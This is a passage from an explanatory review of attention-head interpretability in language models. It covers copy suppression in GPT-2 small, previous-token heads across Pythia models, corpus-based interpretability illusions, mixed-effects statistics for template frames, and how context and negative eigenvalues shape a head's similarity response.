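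The head's weights also fit the description. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended to each token in the vocabulary in turn. For 85 per cent of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. The exceptions included many function words such as "of" and "the".

To estimate how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else. They kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the token it is reading from, and only for the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Averages replaced the rest. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

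effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect removed)

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. The result was 76.9 per cent, so if removing the head's direct effect shifts the predictions by 1 unit, keeping only copy suppression leaves a shift of 0.23.

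The figure is sensitive to the method. Copy suppression explained 82 per cent of the head's effect when measured by the average change in the model's error, but 45 per cent when increases and decreases in error could not offset each other. The procedure also tends to give high values. Keeping the same kinds of output or attention preserved more than half of the effect for many other late heads, although 10.7 had the highest value of all. In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the head's attention from the predicted words alone, and the share explained fell to 25 per cent. It rose to 61 per cent after adjustments, one of which let related words count. The head does suppress related words, such as "prison" after "prisons". The name templates could hardly have shown this, because first names offer few such pairs.

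McDougall and colleagues explained a larger share of one head's behaviour across a whole training distribution than anyone had before. They conclude that a component can appear to follow an algorithm for a particular task when it is carrying out a broader one. The head they studied, 10.7, looks defective on the name sentences because it lowers the logit of the right answer, but the same behaviour reduces the model's average error on web text.

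### Measuring one behaviour across many models

Natural text can also show how widespread a simple behaviour is. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how strongly heads attend to the immediately preceding token. This requires no template, since every token except the first has a predecessor. He used the Natural Stories Corpus, which consists of ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

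R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ A_h(i, i − 1)

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it. Suppose "She liked the friendly lamb" has five tokens, and the weights from the last four to their predecessors are 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The score is then 0.7, so on average the head gives 70 per cent of its attention to the preceding token.

Trott applied the measure to four sizes of Pythia model, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in nine versions trained on the same data but from different random starting weights. He tested every version at 16 points in its training, which makes 576 snapshots, and tracked the highest score of any head.

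Heads that attend mainly to the preceding token appeared in all the models at about the same time, around training step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across all models. The trajectories of same-size versions had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of different-size models correlated at 0.95. Larger models developed the behaviour slightly earlier and faster and reached higher scores.

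The location of these heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the version. A claim about when the behaviour develops will probably hold for another version of the same model, but a claim about a particular head in a particular layer may not.

The score doesn't measure whether a model uses what these heads read. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls the measure purely behavioural and says that establishing a function would take a causal intervention.

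### Confounds, misleading examples and the choice of corpus

Critics can point out that the uncontrolled variation in natural text distorts even a measure as simple as Trott's. If a model processes each sentence separately, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens scores 0.21 on a ten-token sentence and 0.08 on a forty-token one, although it doesn't favor the preceding token in either. Comparisons between the Pythia models are safer, because Trott used the same stories for all of them. He also tried other measures, such as dividing a head's attention to the preceding token by its attention to the current token, and his findings about timing held up but those about layers did not.

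Defenders reply that researchers can use natural text to find out what a head does and then test the explanation with controlled sentences. Most of the work in this section proceeded this way, but the reply concedes that natural text alone can miss the limits of a head's behavior. Luger and colleagues found from ordinary text that the line-width head joins the two parts of a year. When they tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had seen no sign of this limit in the passages or the features.

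Luger and colleagues found another head even harder to interpret from examples, since its strongest ones mostly involved places but followed no obvious rule. They then wrote 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", with one foreign city in each list. In 98 per cent of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's matrices produce this effect. A country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream (an average cosine similarity of 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), but the matrices turn them into a query and keys that point in clearly different directions (−0.47). When the researchers went back to the ordinary passages, many still didn't clearly fit the rule they had found.

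One passage, about a trip to Zambia, did make more sense afterwards. The head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the word "a", so the head was again linking a country to something that didn't belong to it. The experiment swapped tokens in a passage that someone had written for another purpose, so it kept the control of a template while testing the head where it was known to be active.

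Relying on a head's strongest examples can mislead, because the head may behave differently when its response is moderate. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues also looked at examples from lower ranges of activation. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression explained 77 per cent of a head's effect overall, but 88 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where removing the head mattered most, so looking only at those cases would have made the explanation seem more complete than it was. Averaging over all cases avoids this problem but can hide heads that respond to rare patterns. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that its scores on natural text understate induction heads, because the repetition they respond to is rare there.

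A corpus is also only a sample of language, and it can mislead in much the same way as a template. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from online novels described characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Each corpus alone supported a clear interpretation of the neuron, but the three interpretations had nothing in common.

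Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four corpora, so neuron 221 was not unusual. Random directions in BERT's vector space produced patterns just as convincing as those of real neurons. They attribute this to the geometry of the space, where each corpus occupies its own region and nearby sentences within a region tend to resemble each other. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to look alike, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model.

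They studied neurons that summarise whole sentences, so the result may not fully carry over to attention heads. But in principle it applies to any method that labels a component from its top examples, including the survey of GPT-2 small. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a similar approach to neurons that promote one particular next token. Its examples come from the Pile, a collection of many different text sources, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper argues that such neurons should behave more consistently than those in BERT, but accepts that the illusion could still arise if a neuron peaked only in one kind of text.

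The explanation of copy suppression is better protected against this problem, because McDougall and colleagues tested it on all kinds of predictions, not just top examples, and on a close substitute for the model's training data. Trott's results were consistent across ten texts, but all ten were English stories, and web pages or computer code might give different scores. A larger sample from the same source would not settle this. The Quora corpus contained 164,246 sentences, but a researcher who used only that corpus would have concluded that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs.

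## The case for varying the sentence frame on purpose

Adding a hundred modifiers to "She liked the ___ lamb" has the same weakness as adding a hundred thousand questions from Quora, because the sample grows but every example still comes from one setting. A third design keeps the token swap, because it isolates a cause, and repeats it in many different frames. Its supporters treat these frames as a sample from the much larger number they could have chosen.

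### What a second frame adds

With several frames, a researcher can separate the parts of a head's attention score that a single frame leaves mixed. It helps to take out the overall mean μ first:

score(w, c) = μ + a(w) + b(c) + m(w, c)

The token effect a(w) and the frame effect b(c) are now departures from that mean. The last part, m(w, c), is the token-by-frame interaction, which is whatever the other three parts do not predict.

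Suppose a head at "lamb" gives the following scores (all invented) to the modifier.

| Frame | "marinated" | "friendly" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She liked the ___ lamb | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| The cook asked about the ___ lamb | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| He had never seen a ___ lamb | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| We still talk about the ___ lamb | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

The overall mean score is 1.75. "Marinated" averages 0.5 above it and the first frame averages 0.25 above it, so the expected score for "marinated" in that frame is 2.5. The actual score is 3.0, which makes the interaction 0.5. For "friendly" in the same frame, the interaction is −0.5. The 2-point difference between the two words in the first frame is therefore 1 point of token effect and 1 point of interaction.

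The first row alone could not have shown this split. The other rows establish it for these four frames, but they are weak evidence about a fifth. The four differences vary so much that a 95 per cent confidence interval for their mean runs from about −0.7 to 2.7, which means the head might prefer "friendly" on average.

Interactions large enough to reverse a result occur in language models. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to count "mango" in lists of the words "mango" and "peach". With lists of ten words, raising the share of "mango" from 50 to 70 per cent cut the model's accuracy from 89 to 70 per cent. With lists of thirty, the same change raised accuracy from 12 to 19 per cent. Someone who tested only one length and assumed the result held for the other would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

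The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. With lists of twenty, GPT-4 was right 48 per cent of the time when the question came before the list and 76 per cent when it came after. Each figure rests on 500 trials, so the usual formula gives the first a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin accounts for the random choice of lists but not for the choice of wording, which changed the result by 28 points.

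### An old argument from psycholinguistics

Psychologists who study language met this problem decades ago, and Ball and colleagues retell a 1964 thought experiment about it by Edmund Coleman. One researcher believes that people handle nouns better than verbs, another believes the opposite, and in truth there is no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. The first happens to pick easy nouns and the second easy verbs, so both get statistically significant results. Testing more people would make each result firmer, because it would measure the same words more precisely, but it wouldn't make those words more typical of nouns and verbs.

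Herbert Clark named the error in his 1973 paper "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". As Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Clark argued that words and sentences have peculiarities just as participants do, and that a statistical test has to allow for both. Psycholinguists came to demand evidence that a result held beyond the particular materials. They usually ran two tests, one treating the participants as a sample and one treating the words or sentences as a sample, and accepted a result that passed both. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that in extreme cases either test alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which at the usual 5 per cent threshold means at least half the time.

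The lesson did not spread to every neighbouring field. In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and found 63 that used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalise beyond them. They knew of no such study that had modelled both people and stimuli as samples. When they reanalysed existing data, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent in most cases. In their simulations, the inflation grew with more participants and shrank with more stimuli.

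In a study of an attention head, the fillings correspond to the participants in an experiment and the frames correspond to the stimuli. Adding names or modifiers to the same few templates will shrink the error bars, but if the interaction is large, the estimate will hold only for those templates.

Schuurman (2011) summarises a counter-argument from Raaijmakers and others. Clark's criticism assumes that researchers draw the items for each condition independently and at random. If they match the items carefully instead, much of the bias goes away. Template studies match items very closely, since both words of a swap go into the same frame, but this removes the frame effect and not the interaction.

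### Frames as random effects

The modern way to allow for frames is a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that estimates average effects and the variation around them together. Let x be 1 if the modifier is a word for preparing food, such as "marinated", and 0 if it describes temperament, such as "friendly". Then

score = (μ₀ + u) + (δ + v) · x + e

The average score for temperament words is μ₀, and the average advantage of food words is δ. These are the fixed effects, which the researcher wants to generalise. Each frame also has its own u and v, the random effects. The model assumes that these come from bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, and estimates their widths.

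Barr and colleagues explain the difference between u and v with an example about cats. A manufacturer feeds two recipes to seven cats over 28 days and takes 56 measurements of how much they eat. Some cats eat more of everything, just as some frames raise a head's attention to any modifier. The random intercept, u, captures this variation. Some cats also like one recipe better than other cats do, just as some frames widen or reverse the gap between "marinated" and "friendly". The random slope, v, captures this token-by-frame interaction. A model with only random intercepts treats the gap as the same in every frame. Barr and colleagues show that such a model can produce a very high rate of false positives when the gap varies.

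The remaining term, e, means something different for a network than for a cat. The same prompt always gives the same attention score, so e contains no measurement noise, only what is peculiar to one word in one frame. To separate this from v, a researcher needs several food words and several temperament words in each frame. *DEPART* (2026), a comparison of language models across tasks and languages, omits its most detailed interaction for a related reason. With one observation per combination, that term would have been indistinguishable from the noise.

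Some evaluations of language models now account for differences between templates. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests models on math problems generated from templates and translated into many languages. Its regression includes a random effect for each template, so that a hard template isn't mistaken for an effect of the language.

Barr and colleagues recommend including every random effect that the design allows, but Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) warn in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that the fitting procedure may then fail to converge. Four frames are far too few to estimate how widely frames vary, so it is more honest to report the four differences themselves.

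### What 3,000 prompts are worth

Suppose a researcher writes 30 frames and fills each with 100 pairs of modifiers, one word for food and one for temperament in each pair. For every pair she records the difference in attention score. This gives her 3,000 results, but results from the same frame tend to resemble each other. The within-frame correlation ρ measures how much. It is the share of the total variance that lies between frames:

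ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of v between frames and σ² is the variance among pairs within a frame. With k frames and n pairs in each, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

More pairs shrink only the second part. Dividing the whole by (τ² + σ²)/(kn), which would be the variance if all the results were independent, gives the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

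If the correlation is 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 3,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 3,000 / 30.7 ≈ 98 independent ones, and a correct confidence interval is about 5.5 times as wide as one calculated without accounting for the frames.

| Frames | Fillings per frame | Prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts |
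|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 30.7 | 98 |
| 30 | 200 | 6,000 | 60.7 | 99 |
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 30.7 | 195 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.7 | 811 |

Doubling the number of frames doubles the information, whereas doubling the fillings adds only the equivalent of one prompt. At a correlation of 0.3, 30 frames are equivalent to at most 30 / 0.3 = 100 independent prompts, however many fillings she adds. At the same correlation, the limit would be 50 for the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues used and about 3 for a single frame. A single frame also gives no way to estimate the correlation.

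The value of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, collected 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and an effective sample size of 407. But correlations differ between measures, so we can't assume this one applies to attention scores.

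*Who Gets Named* also shows where the correction would be a mistake. Its prompts went to several models, and using the same prompts makes comparisons between those models more precise. Using the same frame likewise helps in a token swap. The raw scores for "marinated" and "friendly" may be highly correlated within a frame because the frame raises both, but subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect. Only the correlation among the differences matters. If the gap between food and temperament words were the same in all frames, that correlation would be zero and the 3,000 results would count in full.

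The formula is approximate in other ways too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which applies it to safety tests built from a few templates, calls it a first-order approximation. The formula also ignores a second source of correlation, the repetition of the same modifiers in every frame. The degrees of freedom need adjusting as well as the effective sample size. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that confidence intervals for texts grouped by author were accurate only if the degrees of freedom also reflected the grouping. For the four frames in the first table, this means multiplying the standard error by 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96.

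### From new words to real sentences

Thirty frames that all resemble "She liked the ___ lamb" would be enough in number but would miss most of the ways sentences differ. Researchers can instead use a graded series of tests, changing one kind of feature at a time.

| Test | Example | What varies for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| New fillings | "She liked the roasted lamb" and "She liked the timid lamb" | The words in the slot |
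| Reworded frame | "The cook asked about the marinated lamb" | The surrounding words, with the modifier still directly before the noun |
| Moved cue | "The lamb that she liked was marinated" | The order and distance of the two words |
| Added preceding text | A paragraph about a farm, then the original sentence | Topic, position in the text, and the number of other tokens a head can read from |
| Matched corpus sentences | Lines from recipes and children's stories with a single-token adjective before "lamb" | Everything writers vary, apart from what the researcher has matched |

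New fillings show whether a head responds to one word or to a class of words, and where the class ends. For example, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 joins the two parts of a year, but only for years up to 1986. Rewording the frame tests the words that the researcher assumed had no effect. When Kissane and colleagues changed "and" to "alongside" in the name sentences, a signal that had survived new names and extra text lost more than half its effect. To affect a head at "lamb", the rewording has to come before that word.

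Moving the cue is a bigger change, because the connection may then appear at a later token and in a different head. Adding an adjective ("the marinated young lamb") is a smaller change that alters the distance between the cue and the ambiguous word but keeps their order. Rivière and Trott apply this approach to heads that respond to ambiguous words.

The best-known test of added preceding text measured what models predict, not what individual attention heads do. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, used minimal pairs, which are nearly identical sentences that differ in grammaticality, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Researchers had usually presented such pairs alone, although the models had been trained on long texts.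 Sinha and colleagues put the same text, up to 1,000 tokens long, before both sentences of a pair. They tested GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family.

Unrelated passages from Wikipedia barely changed accuracy at any length. Grammatical sentences that tested the same rule as the pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and sentences that broke that rule lowered it. When the rule-breaking text was longer than 700 tokens, the largest model's accuracy fell by more than 70 points, to far below chance. Sentences that broke other rules lowered that model's accuracy by up to 20 points.

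Since both sentences of a pair followed the same text, any effect the text had on both equally cancelled out, and the change in accuracy comes entirely from the interaction between the swap and its context. The effect also varies with the kind of preceding text, so a researcher who had tried only Wikipedia passages would have concluded that context hardly matters. Shared words and similar syntax explained little of the effect, and Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the models' ability to pick up a pattern from their input. Their regression gave each set of test pairs its own baseline but not its own slope, so by the standard of Barr and colleagues its significance levels are probably too optimistic, though the shifts of 20 and 70 points don't depend on those levels.

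People's judgements shift with context as well. Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020) found in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* that any preceding context pushed people's ratings of sentences closer together, and that relevant context also raised them. So a model or head whose response changes with the preceding text is not necessarily working badly.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how 57 persona attributes shift a model's answers to 226 questions, and fitted the pattern on two prompt templates. It then changed the wording, the examples in the prompt, or both. After a change of wording, a newly fitted pattern predicted the answers better than an adapted version of the old one in all six comparisons, so even a pattern fitted on two templates was partly specific to them.

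### An explanation that fits its own data

The same thing can happen to an explanation of a head. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, and the second-layer head learned to attend to it.

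Friedman and colleagues then simplified this head using a common interpretability method. They took its queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences, found the few directions that captured most of the variation, and discarded the rest. They put the simplified head back into the model and checked how often the model still made the same prediction.

Their test sets correspond closely to fillings and frames. One set kept the arrangements of opening and closing brackets from training and changed only the bracket types, so that "( ) { }" might become "[ ] ( )". On this set, the model with its head simplified to four dimensions almost always made the same prediction as the original model. A second set used arrangements that had not occurred in training. The original model handled these almost perfectly too, but the simplified one differed from it considerably. Someone who had tested only new fillings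 would have accepted the four-dimensional account and wrongly predicted that the model fails on new structures.

Another simplification was wrong in the other direction. When Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. The original was right only about 75 per cent of the time on these, a weakness that anyone relying on the simplified model would have missed.

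These were tiny networks trained on an artificial language. Larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code also showed gaps when tested on JavaScript, PHP or Go, though not for all predictions. The gaps were larger where the model had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, and smaller where many nearby clues contributed. Much of what researchers want to explain about heads, such as which of two names they copy, looks more like bracket matching.

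### Cost, artificial sentences and the missing population

Writing frames takes work, because somebody has to check that, in each one, every filling is grammatical, the swapped words have the same number of tokens, and the sentence still poses the intended problem. A researcher can generate a hundred names in seconds, but not a hundred good frames. However, using more frames need not take more computing. In the earlier table, 300 frames with 10 fillings each take as many runs as 30 frames with 100, and provide eight times as much evidence. Patching does not get harder either, because positions have to match only within each pair of sentences. To combine results across frames, the researcher lines them up by role ("the modifier", "the noun") instead of by position.

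Another objection is that even thirty invented sentences tend to be short, stand alone and share the habits of whoever wrote them. Corpus sentences only partly solve this, because swapping a word can make a natural sentence absurd, as in a recipe that says to grill the friendly lamb for five minutes. The researcher can instead compare matched corpus sentences without editing them, but those sentences will differ in more than the one word. No step in the series offers both full control and full realism. If the steps agree, though, she has some reason to think that neither the artificial frames nor the uncontrolled differences produced the result.

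The hardest objection is that the frames aren't a sample from any defined population. Treating them as a random effect assumes they were drawn from one, but nobody has a list of all sentences in which "lamb" could have a modifier. Trott notes that researchers similarly can't say what a representative sample of language models would be, and that adding prompts would complicate the question further. Without a defined population, the confidence interval from a mixed-effects model is less trustworthy than it looks.

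One answer is to limit the claim to a population narrow enough to sample from, such as every sentence in OpenWebText with an adjective directly before "lamb". Without such a population, handmade frames are useful mainly for finding failures. If the difference between "marinated" and "friendly" reverses in three frames out of thirty, the claim that the head always responds more strongly to food words is false, whatever the population. Even if the difference holds in all thirty, other kinds of frame could still reverse it. Ball and colleagues add that intuition is a poor guide to which kinds to try, because changes that wouldn't affect a person can affect a language model.

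An average over frames can also hide that a head behaves differently in different frames. Suppose a head's preference for food words is 2 points in half of the frames and 0 in the other half. The mean is 1 point, which matches none of the frames, and the mixed-effects model is wrong to assume a bell-shaped distribution. Plotting the thirty differences would show the two groups. The researcher can then look for what separates them, such as a cooking word earlier in the sentence, and test it by adding or removing that word.

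## How surrounding words change a head's response to similar tokens

If a head's preference for food words is 2 points in half of its frames and 0 in the other half, its response must depend on something besides the two swapped words. Context can affect attention in two ways. The head computes a word's score from vectors that already contain information about the surrounding text, so context can change how strongly the head responds to a similar word. The softmax then weighs that score against the scores of all the other tokens, so context can also change how much attention the word receives even when its score stays the same.

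### Four terms in one score

Split the residual stream x at each token into two parts. The token part t depends only on which token it is. The context part c is everything else, namely the token's position and whatever earlier layers have copied in from other tokens. Let W be the product of the head's query and key matrices, divided by √d, so that query token i gives key token j the score xᵢᵀWxⱼ. Replacing each x by t + c and multiplying out gives

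score(i, j) = tᵢᵀWtⱼ + tᵢᵀWcⱼ + cᵢᵀWtⱼ + cᵢᵀWcⱼ

Only tᵢᵀWtⱼ depends on the two tokens alone. The other terms involve the surroundings of the query, of the key, or of both.

Now put a similar word s and an unrelated word u into the same slot in turn, and suppose for the moment that the swap changes nothing except the token part of the key. The terms with cⱼ cancel, which leaves

difference = tᵢᵀW(tₛ − tᵤ) + cᵢᵀW(tₛ − tᵤ)

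The part with tᵢ is the same in every frame, but the part with cᵢ depends on the words around the query token, so it is one source of the token-by-frame interaction. Suppose the part with tᵢ contributes 1.5 points. The part with cᵢ might add 0.5 in a recipe, for a total of 2, and subtract 1 in a children's story, for a total of 0.5. The head would then look four times as sensitive to similarity in the recipe as in the story.

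From the second layer on, replacing "marinated" in the lamb sentence can change the context parts cᵢ and cⱼ as well as the token part tⱼ. cⱼ can change because the heads that read the words before the modifier use a query that depends on the modifier, so they may pick out different things from the same words. The context part of every later token can also change, so the query can vary even in a fixed frame. A researcher who wants to vary only the key can save the query from one run and patch it into the others.

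The split is also only approximate, because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. Suppose c is as long as t and perpendicular to it. Rescaling then makes the token part smaller by a factor of √2 than it would be if the stream contained only t. If this happens at both the query and the key, tᵢᵀWtⱼ is halved. If c is twice as long as t at both, tᵢᵀWtⱼ falls to a fifth of its original value. Context can therefore flatten a head's similarity response even if it contains nothing that the head responds to. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the scaling factor stays between about 0.15 and 0.175, so treating it as constant does little harm. There is less reason to expect a nearly constant factor in later layers, where the stream contains much more than the token.

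GPT-2 adds positional information to the stream, so position is part of c. Many later models, including Llama 2, instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. As Kamath and colleagues point out, the score then depends on positional information that isn't in the stream. In the formula, W changes with the distance between the two tokens.

### Competition for attention

The softmax can change a head's attention weights when none of the scores in question have changed. Suppose a head gives a similar word a score of 3 and a dissimilar word in the same slot a score of 1. The first token of the text scores 2, and four other words score 0. With the similar word in place, its weight is

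exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2) + 4) ≈ 0.64

With the dissimilar word, the same calculation gives 0.19. The next case adds 60 more words that score 0 and one competing word that scores 3.

| Text | Weight of the similar word | Weight of the dissimilar word | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Long | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.2 |

The head is as sensitive to similarity as before, because the scores are still 3 and 1. But it would seem only a third as sensitive if measured by the difference between the weights, and nearly twice as sensitive if measured by their ratio.

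There is a measure that gets this right. Let R be the sum of exp(score) over all the other tokens. The odds of the word in the slot, meaning its weight divided by the weight of everything else, are

weight / (1 − weight) = exp(score) / R

Dividing the odds for the similar word by the odds for the dissimilar one cancels R and leaves exp(3 − 1) ≈ 7.4 in both texts. The logarithm of this ratio is 2, the original gap between the scores. R cancels only if it is the same for both words, and swapping the words can change R by altering the keys of later tokens. Recording the scores themselves is safer.

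A score shows how the head responds to a pair of tokens, but understanding what the head does for the model also requires the weight, which shows how much that response matters in a given text. In the long text, the head copies much less from the similar word than in the short one. Studies that report only weights mix the head's response to the pair with how much that response matters in the text.

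### How much the competition varies between texts

In the long text above, the extra competition was invented. How much it varies in practice depends on the head, and the first layer of GPT-2 small is the easiest place to see why. No head has written anything to the stream yet, so the context part is just the position. If we ignore the small effect of rescaling, exp(score) is then a position factor multiplied by a token factor f. Let posⱼ be the share of attention that position j would get if all the tokens were identical. For a given query token, the weight of token j is

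weight(j) = posⱼfⱼ / Σₘ posₘfₘ

The sum in the denominator measures how much competition a token faces for the head's attention. Six of the twelve heads (0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10) spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with less on those further back. When the query token is "the", the sum for these heads depends mostly on the token's position in the text, and much less on which text it appears in.

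The explanation is that these heads average over many tokens. If the tokens were drawn independently, the variance of the sum would be

Var(Σ posⱼfⱼ) = Var(f) · Σ posⱼ²

For a head that spreads its attention evenly over m tokens, Σ posⱼ² is 1/m. The standard deviation of the sum is about 0.14 times that of a single f with 50 tokens, and about 0.45 times with 5. Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 attend mainly to the last five tokens, and their sums do vary a lot from text to text.

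Averaging doesn't remove the differences altogether. Head 0.6 favours keywords and head 0.8 favours function words, so their sums depend on the proportion of each in the text. For example, the Bible has many line breaks because of its verses, and its sum is below average for head 0.6 and above average for head 0.8. A word with the same score would therefore get a larger share of head 0.6's attention in the Bible than in most other texts.

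Weights measured in short test sentences may be poor estimates of the weights the same words would get in the middle of an article. The marker that opens each text has a large token factor in these six heads, which reduces the influence of other tokens for about the first 50 positions. A template such as "She liked the ___ lamb" lies entirely within this stretch.

The same six heads also help create the context part that later layers read. Their combined output is roughly a running average of the last 50 tokens, and neurons in the first layer's MLP block use it to detect the kind of text. One neuron responds to religious writing, and another distinguishes British from American contexts. When these neurons' activations are predicted from the running average, the values are noisy at individual tokens, but the predicted firing mostly matches the model's. So by the second layer, the stream at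 "lamb" can differ between a recipe and a children's story, even if the sentence around it is the same.

### A head that prefers related words to identical ones

Head 1.5, in the second layer of GPT-2 small, has the best-described similarity response of any head. "Cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", "red" attends to "blue" and "green", and "Monday" attends to "Tuesday". But a word doesn't attend to itself or to earlier copies of itself. If there is no other word from the same category in the text, the head attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

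The researchers who studied the head tested this with word lists. They picked words by hand from categories such as colours, animals, emotions and numbers, and shuffled them into sequences like "blue sad cat purple purple 24". For each list they wrote down which tokens each word ought to attend to. In a list with several colours, for example, "purple" should attend to "blue" but not to "cat" or another "purple". Let P_q be the total attention that query token q gives to the tokens it ought to attend to. The category score is the average over all the query tokens in Q:

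L = (1 / |Q|) · Σ_q (−ln P_q)

A perfect head would score 0. A head that always put half of its attention in the right place would score 0.69, and one that always put a tenth there would score 2.3. Head 1.5 scored clearly lower than every other head in the model.

The researchers then replaced the output of each earlier component with its average and checked whether the score got worse. The token embeddings (the vectors the model assigns to tokens at the start) and the first MLP block mattered, but the position vectors and the entire first attention layer made almost no difference. This suggested that the head's score depends only on which tokens it compares, that is, on t and not on c in the notation above.

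If the head's scores depend only on the tokens themselves, researchers can compute them without running the model on a text. The researchers passed each token's embedding through the first MLP block, added the result to the embedding, and applied the head's query and key matrices to every pair of tokens. The resulting table showed high scores for different tokens in the same category and low scores for a token paired with itself. The highest-scoring tokens for "red" were other colours, mostly variants of "green", "blue" and "yellow", and did not include "RED" or "Red". When an algorithm grouped some 3,000 common English tokens by these scores, the groups were mostly easy to recognise.

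They also plotted the average score against the cosine similarity of the two tokens' vectors. The score rose with similarity up to about 0.95, then fell. Most pairs had similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, so the peak is based on relatively few pairs, but the fall after it is consistent with the low scores of tokens paired with themselves.

### How negative eigenvalues suppress self-attention

A head's W can favour related words over identical ones because it need not treat all kinds of similarity alike. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew-symmetric part:

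W = (W + Wᵀ)/2 + (W − Wᵀ)/2

The skew-symmetric part always contributes zero to the score of a vector with itself. In head 1.5, the symmetric part reproduced the whole pattern on its own. It can be written in terms of perpendicular directions pₖ (its eigenvectors), each with a number λₖ (its eigenvalue), so that the score of x and y is

Σₖ λₖ (pₖ · x)(pₖ · y)

When x and y are the same vector, each product is a square and can't be negative. A direction with a negative eigenvalue therefore lowers the score of a token with itself. It can raise the score of two different tokens if their components along that direction have opposite signs.

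In an invented example, one direction represents category, with eigenvalue 0.2, and another represents identity, with eigenvalue −0.5. Let "cat" be (3, 1), "dog" (3, −1) and "engine" (0, 1). "Cat" and "dog" have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

| Pair | Original score | Negative eigenvalue multiplied by 0 | Negative eigenvalue multiplied by −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" and "dog" | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.55 |
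| "cat" and "cat" | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.05 |
| "cat" and "engine" | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

With the original eigenvalues, "cat" scores higher with "dog" than with itself. Removing the negative eigenvalue makes the two scores equal, and reversing its sign makes "cat" score higher with itself. "Engine" ranks last in every column.

The researchers did the same to head 1.5. They computed 64 eigenvalues for the symmetric part and multiplied the 33 negative ones by 1.1, 0 or −0.5. As the multiplier fell, tokens' scores with themselves rose, while words from the same category still scored highly with one another.

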